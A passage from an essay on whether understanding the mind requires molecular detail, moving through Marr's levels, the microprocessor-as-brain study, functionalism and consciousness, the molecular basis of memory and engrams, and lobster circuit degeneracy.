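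Marr moved to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, where people were trying to make computers see and finding it far harder than they had expected. He and the physicist Tomaso Poggio wrote down what he thought was missing. Poggio recalls that they started from a scheme in a paper on the fly's visual system, which separated cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) had four levels because it separated mechanisms such as adders and memories from the hardware underneath. People usually quote the three-level version in Marr's 1982 book.

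Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the book's opening chapter, works through the levels with a supermarket cash register.

The top level is what the machine does and why. It adds, and it adds because of what shoppers expect from a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not matter, and neither should paying for them in two piles. Someone who buys an item and returns it should end up having paid nothing. In symbols:

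a + 0 = a, a + b = b + a, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), a + (−a) = 0.

These four rules don't quite define addition, though Marr says they do. A machine that cubed the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would also obey them. A fifth rule is needed, for instance that n one-cent sweets cost n cents. With that rule added, Marr is right that the shop's requirements determine the correct operation, whatever the machine is made of.

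The middle level is how the machine represents numbers and the algorithm it uses to add them. With ordinary decimal digits, it can add the rightmost column first and carry when the sum passes nine. Binary digits or Roman numerals would require a different procedure, and the one for Roman numerals would be very awkward. The bottom level is the physical device, which could be made of gears or transistors. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the cash register. Marr also mentions a computer that two programmers built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which plays noughts and crosses by the standard method that cannot lose.

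The brain's equivalent, and one of Marr's main research problems, is how people see depth. The two eyes see slightly different images, and the shift in an object's position between them depends on its distance. To use that shift, the brain has to match each mark in the left image to the corresponding mark in the right. Bela Julesz had shown that people can do this with fields of random dots, which contain nothing to recognise. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, derives two rules from facts about the physical world. A mark on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each mark should have at most one match. Matter holds together in surfaces, so depth should change smoothly almost everywhere.

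Marr and Poggio then designed an algorithm that follows the rules, a network in which each possible match suppresses its rivals and supports neighbouring matches at the same depth until the network settles on one answer. It could fuse random-dot images. By 1979 they had a second algorithm based on the same rules about surfaces. Measurements of what people can and cannot see, which involved no study of proteins, had by then convinced them that the brain uses something like the second algorithm and not the first.

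This is the strongest kind of evidence for the levels argument, because researchers made progress on a real capacity of the brain without studying molecules. Marr thought they had to start at the higher levels. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since feathers make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) applied the same point to Stent's work on the leech. He admired that work and wrote that it explains precisely how a leech swims, but that "such results will not teach us how we see". He even guessed that biologists would need levels of explanation to understand how genes control growth, and Brenner would soon concede something similar.

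Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". In the book, an imaginary critic points out that neurons might be unable to carry out the best solution to a problem and might use a less demanding one instead. Marr agrees, and thinks this has happened with judging an object's shape from its shading. People do this poorly, although there are equations that do it well, so the brain probably uses what he calls a poor man's version. Someone who studied only the problem and not the hardware would have explained an ability that people do not have.

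Some facts about vision are explained entirely at the lowest level. A suitable mixture of three coloured lights can match any colour, which Marr attributes to people having three types of cone, the colour-sensitive cells in the eye. Each type makes a different light-absorbing protein. A man who has inherited a faulty gene for one of these proteins needs only two lights to match any colour, and he confuses colours that other people can tell apart. However good the computational theory of colour vision is, an optician must know which protein is missing or altered to predict which colours he will confuse. The optician doesn't need to sequence any DNA, though, because printed plates of coloured dots will usually reveal which protein is affected. The levels argument shows that an explanation of seeing need not include proteins, but it doesn't justify ignoring them when predicting what a particular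 person will see.

### A chip instead of a brain

Marr thought that recording from individual elements would not explain an information-processing system, and that someone who did this to a computer would probably be unable to tell what any element was doing. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), applying the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and traced its wiring, which gave a complete map of its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches). From that map, a program could simulate the chip exactly, down to the voltage on each wire. Jonas and Kording used three games as the chip's "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them,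 so the experiments cover ten seconds in which each game starts up.

They knew what a good answer would look like, because electrical engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. These include registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which contains adders. Adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Most of this description doesn't mention individual transistors.

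The first analysis applied an algorithm built for connectomes to the chip's wiring diagram. The algorithm grouped the transistors in one part of the chip according to their connections. Some of the groups had a specific function, such as storing a digit, but the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and the groups gave little idea of how the chip computes.

Next they damaged the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on. All three games still started after damage to any one of 1,565 transistors. Damaging any one of another 1,560 stopped all the games, and 186 were necessary for only one game. These 186 do simple things such as adding, which one game happened to need during its first seconds and the others did not, so calling any of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be a mistake.

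Jonas and Kording then treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last dot on the screen, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond to features of an image. But none of the examples they picked out was directly related to brightness. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated although the chip as a whole was highly coordinated, as researchers also find in real neurons. Switching averaged over a region showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation, and Jonas and Kording learned nothing about it from them.

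Two of the methods partly worked. One tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another, which researchers often take as a sign of influence. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the part that holds running results. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it reported influence between two halves of the decoder that work separately. The other method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but knowing about those signals would not explain how the chip adds two numbers.

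Jonas and Kording concluded that more data would not be enough, because they already knew every part of the chip, every connection and the exact rule by which each part responds. That was sufficient to predict everything the chip would do, but their methods still didn't explain it. Their result counts against the hope that a complete inventory of a brain's proteins or synapses will lead to understanding. They added that if they had known processors contain adders, they could have looked for one, which is very close to Marr's argument for starting with the problem.

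The simulation did require some lower-level knowledge. The programmers had to know that a transistor is a switch and how it responds to its inputs, but not the chemistry of silicon. The corresponding rule for neurons is much harder to get. Jonas and Kording note that a wiring diagram of a brain does not yet include the type of transmitter and ion channel at each synapse, and that a brain has hundreds of types of neuron, while the chip has one type of transistor.

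### What critics said about the chip

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some of the audience told him they had had the same idea years before, and others said he was attacking a straw man. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought that Jonas and Kording had put into words what most thoughtful people in the field already believed. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Engineers designed the chip to give the same response every time, with its software separate from its hardware, whereas the brain evolved, varies its responses, has spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewires itself as it learns. He argued that methods that fail on the chip may still work on the brain.

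Jonas and Kording had conceded most of these differences in advance, and some of them, such as variable responses, spare circuits and rewiring, should make a brain harder, not easier, to analyse than a chip. Sejnowski's remark about evolution is more promising. Neuroscientists may learn more from tuning in a brain than in a chip, for example, if evolution has given whole populations of neurons stable and specialised functions, as it seems to have done with the face cells of macaques.

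A more practical criticism is that Jonas and Kording left out the best experiments. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes how a researcher might reverse engineer a processor by imposing signals on its parts, not just observing or destroying them. Someone who controlled the inputs to one transistor would quickly learn that it is a switch. Doing the same with small groups of transistors would reveal the logic gates, and larger groups would reveal the adders. With the wiring diagram, the researcher might then work out the whole hierarchy. Neuroscientists can now stimulate small groups of chosen neurons in a similar way, but they don't know what the brain's equivalents of adders are, or whether it has any.

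Destroying parts one at a time can also hide the importance of those that can do each other's jobs. Removing either one does nothing, but removing both is fatal, so an experimenter who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* adds that damage at one site can change activity at distant sites with no direct connection to it, so the results can mislead much as correlations do.

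A chip may also be the wrong test object. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using artificial networks instead, because they acquire their abilities by training and so resemble brains more than a designed processor does. However, there is no textbook account of how a trained network works against which to check the results. According to the paper, failure would still be informative, because if extensive analysis never finds a simple description of such a network, neuroscientists might have to reconsider whether one exists for the brain.

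### Does a mind depend on its material?

Sejnowski said that in the brain "the software is the hardware". If he is right, Marr's bottom level may be harder to separate from the other two than it is in a cash register. Brette similarly objects in *Brains as computers* that a computer is a machine someone can program, but it is not clear who or what programs a brain, except as a metaphor for learning or evolution.

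The philosopher Rosa Cao worked out the consequences for multiple realisation in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning its causes and effects, and not by its material. Without disputing this, Cao asked how finely someone has to describe the roles. A surgeon might replace one neuron with an electronic part that fires exactly when the neuron would have. But a real neuron also responds to nitric oxide, a gas that drifts through cell membranes, and with use it changes which genes it expresses and grows or loses synapses. If those things are part of what the neuron contributes to thinking, the replacement must do them too, and to do them all it may have to be a living cell or something very like one. On this view, functionalism could be true even if, in practice, only neurons could fill the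 roles.

How far this applies depends on the capacity. Marr described a silicon chip built to apply the same filter to an image that he thought the retina applies. That role is coarse enough for both neurons and silicon to fill. Cao's argument is more plausible for learning, because a neuron has to change physically to learn, and how it changes affects what it can learn next. Even there, her argument bears more directly on building a substitute brain than on explaining a real one. An engineer replacing a neuron would need to know everything it does, but a scientist explaining how people see depth can ignore most of it.

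All these arguments are about capacities such as adding, seeing depth or recognising a face. Explaining a capacity means showing how a system gets from its input to the right response. Any system that responds correctly to its input has the capacity, so a pocket calculator really does add. Consciousness may be different, because being conscious means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Two systems could conceivably respond in the same way although only one of them felt anything.

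The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness may depend on being alive. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, and a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness is itself a kind of computation, which Seth thinks people assume too readily. Brains have no clean division between software and hardware, and their activity unfolds in continuous physical time, whereas an algorithm stays the same however slowly it runs. Seth also draws on the idea that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. He thinks its most basic predictions are about the body, because the organism has to keep its temperature, blood chemistry and so on within limits to stay alive. He traces emotion and the sense of self to this regulation, and the regulation to metabolism, by which living cells continually rebuild themselves. He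 considers this account a serious possibility but does not claim to have proved it.

Functionalists have a well-known reply, which the philosopher David Chalmers set out in 1995. Suppose that surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with parts that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so at every stage they say that they see red as vividly as ever. If experience depends on living matter, it must either vanish when one particular neuron is replaced, which seems arbitrary, or fade gradually while the person sincerely insists that nothing has changed. Chalmers found both very implausible and concluded that systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. Functionalists can also argue that if metabolism matters because it regulates something, a machine could presumably regulate the same thing.

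Cao's point weakens the reply, because there may be no non-living parts that do exactly the same job. Chalmers needs such parts to be possible only in principle, but if they are not possible in practice, we can learn little from the thought experiment about machines that people could build. The disagreement is hard to settle with evidence, because the subject would give the same reports whichever side was right, and scientists have no agreed test for consciousness that doesn't rely on reports or behaviour.

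Seth's account does not support the prerequisite claim. Living matter in his sense is matter that maintains itself through metabolism, a function that many combinations of molecules can carry out. Bacteria and people both maintain themselves this way, with very different genomes and largely different sets of proteins.

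## From 1973: explaining memory by its molecules

Marr and Poggio made a lot of progress on depth vision without studying proteins. Memory looks less open to that approach, because a brain that remembers something for a year has to change physically and stay changed. Biologists have traced much of that change to particular molecules, and no other mental capacity makes a stronger case for the molecular approach.

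The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them strengthens, and that memories reside in groups of neurons joined in this way. Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo published the first good evidence of such strengthening in 1973, from the hippocampus, a curled structure deep in the brain. The surgeon William Scoville had discovered its importance to memory by accident twenty years earlier, when he removed most of it from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat epilepsy and left him unable to form lasting memories of events. Bliss and Lømo gave the fibres entering a rabbit's hippocampus a few seconds of rapid electrical pulses. A single pulse then produced a bigger response than before, and in 15 of 18 rabbits the increase lasted between 30 minutes and 10 hours. Neuroscientists call this lasting increase long-term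 potentiation, or LTP.

### How a synapse gets stronger

At most excitatory synapses in the hippocampus, the sending neuron releases the transmitter glutamate, and the receiving neuron has two main kinds of receptor for it. AMPA receptors open as soon as glutamate binds and let in sodium, which excites the cell. NMDA receptors also bind glutamate, but at the neuron's resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks the pore, and it leaves only when the voltage rises well above rest. An NMDA receptor therefore opens fully only if the sending neuron has just released glutamate while the receiving neuron is strongly excited, which is the coincidence that Hebb's rule requires.

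An open NMDA receptor lets in calcium, which attaches to a small protein called calmodulin, and together they switch on an enzyme, CaMKII. Its dozen or so similar units can add phosphate groups to one another, which keeps the enzyme partly active after the calcium has gone. More AMPA receptors then reach the synapse and stay there, so the next release of glutamate lets more current into the cell. The spine, the small bulge on the receiving neuron where the synapse sits, also grows. In 2023 Ulli Bayer's group in Colorado reported that CaMKII can start LTP by binding to the NMDA receptor, even when a drug blocks its action as an enzyme. Neuroscientists had long assumed that it caused these changes by adding phosphate to other proteins.

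LTP that lasts more than a few hours also needs new proteins. A neuron has thousands of synapses and supplies the ones it is strengthening partly by building proteins right next to them. Oswald Steward, who discovered the machinery for this, told Brodsky (2026), in *The discovery that changed how scientists think about memory*, that the finding did not fit what others in the field were thinking. He shared the 2026 Kavli Prize in Neuroscience with Christine Holt, Kelsey Martin and Erin Schuman for work on this local protein production.

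### Breaking the chain in a living animal

LTP might have been just an effect of electrically stimulating tissue. To link it to memory, biologists had to block a step in the molecular process that produces it and see whether an animal stopped remembering.

In 1986 Richard Morris and colleagues did this with AP5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors. Morris had designed a test in which a rat swims in a pool of cloudy water to find a platform hidden below the surface, and has to learn the platform's position from objects around the room. A pump fed AP5 steadily into the rats' brains while they trained. The treated rats learned poorly, and when the experimenters took the platform away, the rats showed no preference for the quarter of the pool where it had been. The drug also blocked LTP in the hippocampus, although ordinary signals still got through. Treated rats could learn which of two visible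 platforms would hold their weight, so the drug had not simply left them unable to see, swim or learn.

Alcino Silva, working with Susumu Tonegawa at MIT, studied the next step in the chain. In 1992 they described mice that lacked the gene for the hippocampus's main form of CaMKII. LTP was usually weak or absent in slices of their brains, and the mice were bad at finding the hidden platform, though they could learn to swim to one they could see. However, they had lacked this form of the enzyme throughout their bodies since conception, and they were unusually jumpy.

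Joe Tsien, also in Tonegawa's laboratory, removed most of that doubt in 1996. His group placed short DNA tags on either side of the gene for an essential part of the NMDA receptor, and added a gene for an enzyme that cuts out whatever lies between the tags. Only certain neurons made the enzyme, mainly those in a region of the hippocampus called CA1, and only from a few weeks after birth. The mice lost LTP in CA1 but not in the neighbouring dentate gyrus, and they did badly with the hidden platform. Their place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, responded to larger and less sharply defined areas than usual. In 1999 Tsien's group did the reverse, giving mice extra copies of a gene whose product keeps the NMDA receptor open for longer, and these mice did better than normal ones on several memory tests.

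Other experiments complicate this link. Morris's group found in 1995 that rats which had already learned one pool could learn a second while on AP5. In 2012 David Bannerman and colleagues at Oxford removed the receptor from both CA1 and the dentate gyrus, and their mice found the hidden platform as well as normal mice did. But the mice couldn't choose between two identical markers when only one had a platform beneath it. Bannerman suspected that in Tsien's mice the loss of the receptor had spread to the cortex. So NMDA receptors clearly matter for learning, but the claim that LTP in CA1 stores the platform's location is much less secure.

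Eric Kandel chose an animal simple enough that he could trace a memory from skin to muscle. The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a small spout. One electric shock to the tail strengthens this reflex for minutes, and several strengthen it for days. Kandel's group grew a sensory neuron and a motor neuron together in a dish and replaced the shock with serotonin, a transmitter that the shock releases in the animal. One dose raised the level of a messenger molecule, cyclic AMP, which switched on an enzyme that made potassium channels close. The sensory neuron's pulses then lasted longer and released more transmitter. Five spaced doses strengthened the connection for more than a day and led to new synapses, but only if the neurons could make new proteins.

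With repeated doses, the enzyme also moves into the nucleus and activates CREB, a transcription factor. In 1990 Pramod Dash, Binyamin Hochner and Kandel injected sensory neurons with short pieces of DNA to which CREB binds, drawing it away from the cell's own genes. This blocked the day-long strengthening but not the brief kind. Similarly, Silva's new laboratory found in 1994 that mice with a damaged CREB gene remembered their training after half an hour but had forgotten it by the next day.

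### Bickle and Craver

The philosopher John Bickle holds that results like these explain memory, a "ruthless" reductionism he set out in *Philosophy and Neuroscience* (2003). On his account, biologists have explained a behaviour when they intervene in a molecule or cell, the animal's behaviour changes as they predicted, and they know how the affected neurons connect to the muscles. Psychologists had long known that a blow to the head can erase recent memories but spare older ones, and they explained this by saying that new memories need time to consolidate. Bickle argued that CREB and the genes it switches on now explain what consolidation is. Psychologists showed biologists where to look, but in his view psychology explains nothing further once biologists have found the molecular chain. A strength of his account is that he took this standard from what molecular neuroscientists themselves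 treat as success.

Carl Craver, another philosopher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same research in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). He described the mechanism as parts nested within parts. A mouse finds its way around a pool partly by forming a map in its hippocampus, the hippocampus forms the map partly by strengthening certain synapses, and those synapses strengthen because NMDA receptors open. Tsien's group removed the receptor from CA1 because earlier researchers had damaged the hippocampus and recorded place cells there. The group also needed place cells to show how losing the receptor leaves a mouse unable to find its way. Craver added that biologists use two kinds of experiment to test whether a part belongs to a mechanism. They alter the part and watch the animal, which is all that Bickle's recipe covers, and they also train the animal and watch the part.

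Bickle can answer that Craver has described how biologists find an explanation, which need not be part of the explanation itself. But the same molecules do other jobs elsewhere. NMDA receptors and CaMKII in the spinal cord help to make injured skin oversensitive, and CREB helps the liver to release glucose during a fast. The change in the hippocampus contributes to a memory of a pool because of which neurons its synapses connect and what those neurons respond to, and a list of molecular steps doesn't include that. Craver has the stronger argument on this point. However, nobody could have learned from a circuit diagram that a drug which stops protein production could leave a memory intact in the afternoon but gone the next day.

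The prerequisite claim does not follow from any of these experiments. They show that animals need certain molecules in order to remember, and it is a further step to say that people need to understand those molecules first. Hebb had the rule decades before anyone understood the NMDA receptor, and modellers write a simple version of it as

Δw = η x y

where x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, w is the strength of the synapse between them, and η is how fast it learns. AP5 amounts to setting η close to zero. A theorist can work out what a network of such synapses will remember without knowing what η consists of, but cannot predict what a particular rat will remember without knowing its value. That is the measurement claim. A wiring diagram does not supply η, and the simulations of the fly's brain that followed from 2024 left learning out.

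### How a memory outlasts its molecules

Memories can last a lifetime, but the proteins at a synapse last for hours or days. In 1984 Francis Crick asked how memories could outlast these proteins. He and John Lisman independently suggested that a group of molecules might hold its state while new copies replace those that break down.

Todd Sacktor in New York thought the molecule was PKMζ. Most enzymes of its family have a section that keeps them switched off until a signal arrives, but PKMζ lacks it and is always on. In 2006 Sacktor's group trained rats to avoid the part of a slowly rotating platform where they received shocks, and a day later injected the hippocampus with ZIP, a short protein fragment designed to block PKMζ. The rats lost the memory. Yadin Dudai's group in Israel then used ZIP in the cortex to remove rats' aversion to a taste weeks after they had learned it.

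In January 2013 two American teams reported that mice born without the PKMζ gene had normal LTP and normal memories. ZIP still worked on these mice, so it had to be acting on something other than PKMζ. Many neuroscientists gave up on the enzyme.

Another possibility was that mice that had never had PKMζ were using a substitute, a problem that critics of Jonas and Kording's chip experiments had warned about. Sacktor's group proposed that the substitute was a closely related enzyme, PKCι/λ. Tsokas and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial*, removed both enzymes. They found that PKCι/λ, which is normally active only briefly, stays active in mice without PKMζ and sustains their LTP and long-term memory.

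By then the group also had an answer to how an enzyme that drifts around the cell could strengthen only the right synapses. In 2024 it reported that a scaffolding protein called KIBRA, whose gene others had linked to memory performance in people, marks those synapses and holds PKMζ there. *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory* (Hsieh, Cano and colleagues, 2026) reviews two inhibitors that keep the proteins apart. K-ZAP copies the stretch of KIBRA that binds PKMζ, while ζ-stat is a small molecule that binds a different part of PKMζ. Both reverse established LTP and erase spatial memories. Unlike ZIP, ζ-stat has no effect on memory in mice without PKMζ.

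A single pair of the two proteins still cannot last for a month, because when the pair separates, both molecules soon break down. The group's mathematical model suggested that a cluster of three or more pairs could last, since the remaining pairs would hold a place for new molecules. Hsieh and colleagues used AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein shapes, to work out where the pairs would join, which was also where ζ-stat binds. They then trained mice, waited four weeks, injected ζ-stat and tested them two days later, when the drug had gone. The treated mice had lost the memory. Each group had only five mice, and nobody has yet shown that such clusters exist at the synapses of a living animal.

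Support has also come from other laboratories. Kwon, in *Memories Erased from Snail Neurons*, describes work on *Aplysia* in which blocking particular enzymes removed one memory held at a neuron and left another in place. Amoah, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Generating models for isoform-specific PKM-KIBRA interactions with BIFC, stabilization and AlphaFold 3*, favour the related idea that specialised synapses rely on persistently active enzymes to hold a memory. However, mice with about two and a half times the normal amount of KIBRA have poor spatial memory, as do mice that lack it, according to *From Synapses to Circuits*.

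Sacktor told PsyPost, in *Scientists discover glue that holds memory together in fascinating neuroscience breakthrough*, that biologists now have "a fundamental biological understanding of how memory can last for years". If the cluster model is right, that is a fair claim about duration. But the same clusters would preserve any memory, so they cannot explain why one memory is of a pool and another is of a taste. The substitution also counts against Bickle, because a normal mouse and one without PKMζ can remember the same thing using different enzymes, which looks very much like Fodor's multiple realisation within a single species.

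### Memories that came back

Drugs that stop cells from making protein cause amnesia if an animal receives them soon after training. Most researchers concluded that the memory had never formed properly. Tonegawa's laboratory, which had produced the CaMKII and CA1 mice, raised a surprising objection.

Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, used mice whose neurons made a light-sensitive ion channel if they were active during training. Light could later activate these engram cells, the neurons that carry the trace of a memory. The mice received foot shocks in a distinctive box, and immediately afterwards some received anisomycin, which blocks protein production. Back in the box a day later, the treated mice froze in fear much less than the untreated mice. The next day, Ryan and colleagues put all the mice in a different box and shone light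 on the engram cells. Both groups froze equally. Back in the original box, the treated mice still seemed to have forgotten.

The engram cells of the treated mice lacked the stronger synapses and extra spines found in untreated mice, but they still connected preferentially to engram cells in the next region of the hippocampus. Ryan and colleagues proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory, and that strengthening the synapses, through LTP and the proteins that sustain it, makes it possible to retrieve the memory.

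Abdou and colleagues, in *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams* (2018), got a different result after inducing what they called complete amnesia for a fear of a sound. Shining light on the nerve fibres that carry sound signals to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, no longer brought the memory back. Two Korean studies may explain the difference. Hong and colleagues, in *Protein Synthesis Blockade Prevents Fear Memory Reactivation* (2026), found that one dose of anisomycin stops synapses between engram cells from growing but lets most of the new ones form. Blocking protein production for six hours prevented both and abolished recall by light. Kim, Hong and Kaang, in *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall* (2026), combined anisomycin with a second drug. The eight mice given anisomycin alone froze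 when the light came on, as Ryan's had, but the seven given both drugs did not.

So Ryan's dose was probably too weak to stop the connections from forming. His idea about connections could still be right, but the connections need new protein too. Kim and colleagues did not examine their mice's synapses, and a stronger drug may have done other damage. Neither side explains well why a second dose of the same kind of drug just before the test can bring the memory back, as *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* reports. In *Rehebbilitating Memory*, Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2016) argue that the amnesia comes from difficulty retrieving the memory, not from missing changes at synapses.

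Researchers also dispute whether engram cells preferentially connect to one another. In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025), Uytiepo and colleagues used an electron microscope to reconstruct the connections between two regions of the hippocampus and found no strong preference. The engram cells had instead gained more multi-synaptic boutons, swellings on the axon that each contact several spines.

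These boutons turned up again in August 2026 in *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention*, for which Lin and colleagues put mice into a state like hibernation. More than half the synapses in the hippocampus disappeared and firing fell by about 70%, GEN reports in *Long term memory loss secrets revealed with artificial hibernation*. After the mice woke, their memories were as good as before, and sometimes better. Large spines were as likely to vanish as small ones, even though LTP produces large spines. Synapses on multi-synaptic boutons were more likely to survive, as were clusters of synapses between engram cells. Lin told GEN that this is only a correlation so far.

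That is hard to reconcile with the view that a memory is the sum of its strengthened synapses. But many of the lost spines grew back in the same places, so something presumably marks the place while the spine is missing, and it could be a molecule.

### Gallistel's objection to the synapse

The psychologist Randy Gallistel doubts that synapses store memories, and he made the case with Adam King in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009). A desert ant wanders in search of food and then runs straight home, so it must keep a running total of how far it has gone and in which direction. A brain has to be able to read such a number back to use it later. Gallistel argues that the strength of a synapse is unsuited to storing it. Ten pairings of two signals a second apart might leave a synapse as strong as five pairings half a second apart, so the interval could not be recovered from the strength.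 He thinks neurons store numbers in molecules inside the cell, possibly RNA, much as DNA stores a sequence.

His best evidence came from Germund Hesslow's laboratory in Lund in 2014. Fredrik Johansson and colleagues stimulated the inputs to single Purkinje cells in the cerebellum of ferrets and followed each signal with a second one after a fixed delay of 150 to 300 milliseconds. The cells learned to pause their firing at about the time the second signal was due. They still did so after a drug blocked the neighbouring inhibitory neurons, which many theorists had expected to do the timing. The interval therefore seems to be stored within the cell.

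The more direct evidence for RNA is weaker. In 2018 David Glanzman's group in Los Angeles took RNA from sea slugs that had received tail shocks and injected it into slugs that had not. The injected slugs then reacted to touch for longer, but this could be general jumpiness that carries no information about any event. Glanzman also co-wrote *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019), which found that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, though conclusive proof was still missing.

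Gallistel's argument about a single synapse is sound, but brains have trillions of them, and many synapses that respond differently to the same history can jointly preserve an interval that none of them holds alone. Trained artificial networks keep everything they have learned in the strengths of their connections. No one has identified the molecule Gallistel's theory requires, or explained how firing would write a number into it and read it out again. If he is right, though, a perfect map of every synapse would contain no memories, and researchers would have to read the molecules inside each cell. That would be the strongest support yet for the molecular side, though Gallistel reaches his conclusion by Marr's method of first asking what the computation requires.

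### What neuroscientists think

In 2016 a group of leading memory researchers, in *What is memory?* (Poo and colleagues), announced "a clear consensus" that particular sets of synapses store memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, tested this by inviting researchers who had published on engrams and people who had presented at a computational neuroscience conference to take a survey. Only 12.1% of the first group and 7.3% of the second replied, 312 people in total, so the results may not represent the field.

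Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. A majority also thought that extracting a memory from a preserved brain would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. These answers are compatible. If a memory is a pattern of synaptic strengths, and a synapse's strength depends on how many receptors it has, then anyone extracting the memory has to count receptors or measure something that reliably indicates their number.

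The respondents split much more evenly on whether a static map would be enough. 45.6% thought that a map of an entire brain down to the state of its molecules would make it possible in principle to read out at least one specific memory, such as the route through a maze, and 32.1% did not. Respondents also estimated the chance that a brain preserved with current chemical methods under ideal conditions would retain enough information to decode some memories. The median estimate was 41%, but few people gave a figure near that, because the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was 30% among engram researchers and 50% in the conference group, a difference that could be due to chance.

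Survey respondents also estimated the probability that a preserved brain would allow a working emulation that reproduces the animal's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40%, or 62% if researchers had recorded the activity of the animal's brain cells while it was alive. The median predicted dates for an emulation were around 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare memory research with genetics. Geneticists know that three letters of DNA specify one amino acid. Memory researchers mostly agree that synapses matter, but not on which feature of a synapse, if any, corresponds to those three letters.

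## From 2004: rebuilding circuits and brains from their parts

To find out which features of a synapse or a neuron matter, modellers can build a computer model from measured parts, leave some details out, and see whether it still behaves like the original. If it does, the missing details were not necessary for that behaviour. Since 2004 modellers have tried this on systems ranging from three neurons to most of a mouse's cortex.

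### Twenty million lobster circuits

About 30 neurons control a lobster's stomach muscles. Some of them produce the pyloric rhythm, a sequence of three bursts of firing that repeats about every second and a half. A small group of pacemaker neurons fires first, then a single neuron called LP, then a group called PY. Physiologists had worked out the synapses between these neurons, all inhibitory, long before 2004. The pacemaker neurons burst on their own and silence LP and PY, which rebound and fire when the pacemaker burst ends. LP recovers sooner because the pacemaker neurons inhibit it mainly through a fast synapse, whose effect soon wears off, and PY mainly through a slow one.

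Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely a lobster has to set the strengths of these synapses and the numbers of ion channels in each neuron. They used a simplified circuit with one model neuron for each of the three groups. Each neuron had several types of ion channel, and each type had a maximal conductance, a measure of how much current it passes when all its channels are open, and so roughly of how many channels there are. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different mixtures of channels. Seven synapses joined the neurons. Four of these could take any of five strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens (the unit of conductance), and the three that ended on PY could take any of six. The number of possible circuits was therefore

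5 × 5 × 6 × 5<sup>4</sup> × 6<sup>3</sup> = 20,250,000.

Prinz and colleagues simulated all of the circuits, which took a cluster of computers several months. About four million, or 20%, fired in the right order. They then applied a stricter test, measuring 15 features of the real rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed only if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

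The circuits that passed had very little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged in strength from zero to 100 nanosiemens. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of them. Physiologists had already found that this synapse is weak in real lobsters. Even when Prinz and colleagues picked one circuit and looked for others within 10% of it on all 15 features, they found hundreds, and most of the synapses still covered the whole range.

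Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, meaning that different settings of a circuit's components produce nearly the same behaviour. It is a mild case of Fodor's multiple realisation, since the circuits use the same kinds of channel and synapse in different amounts.

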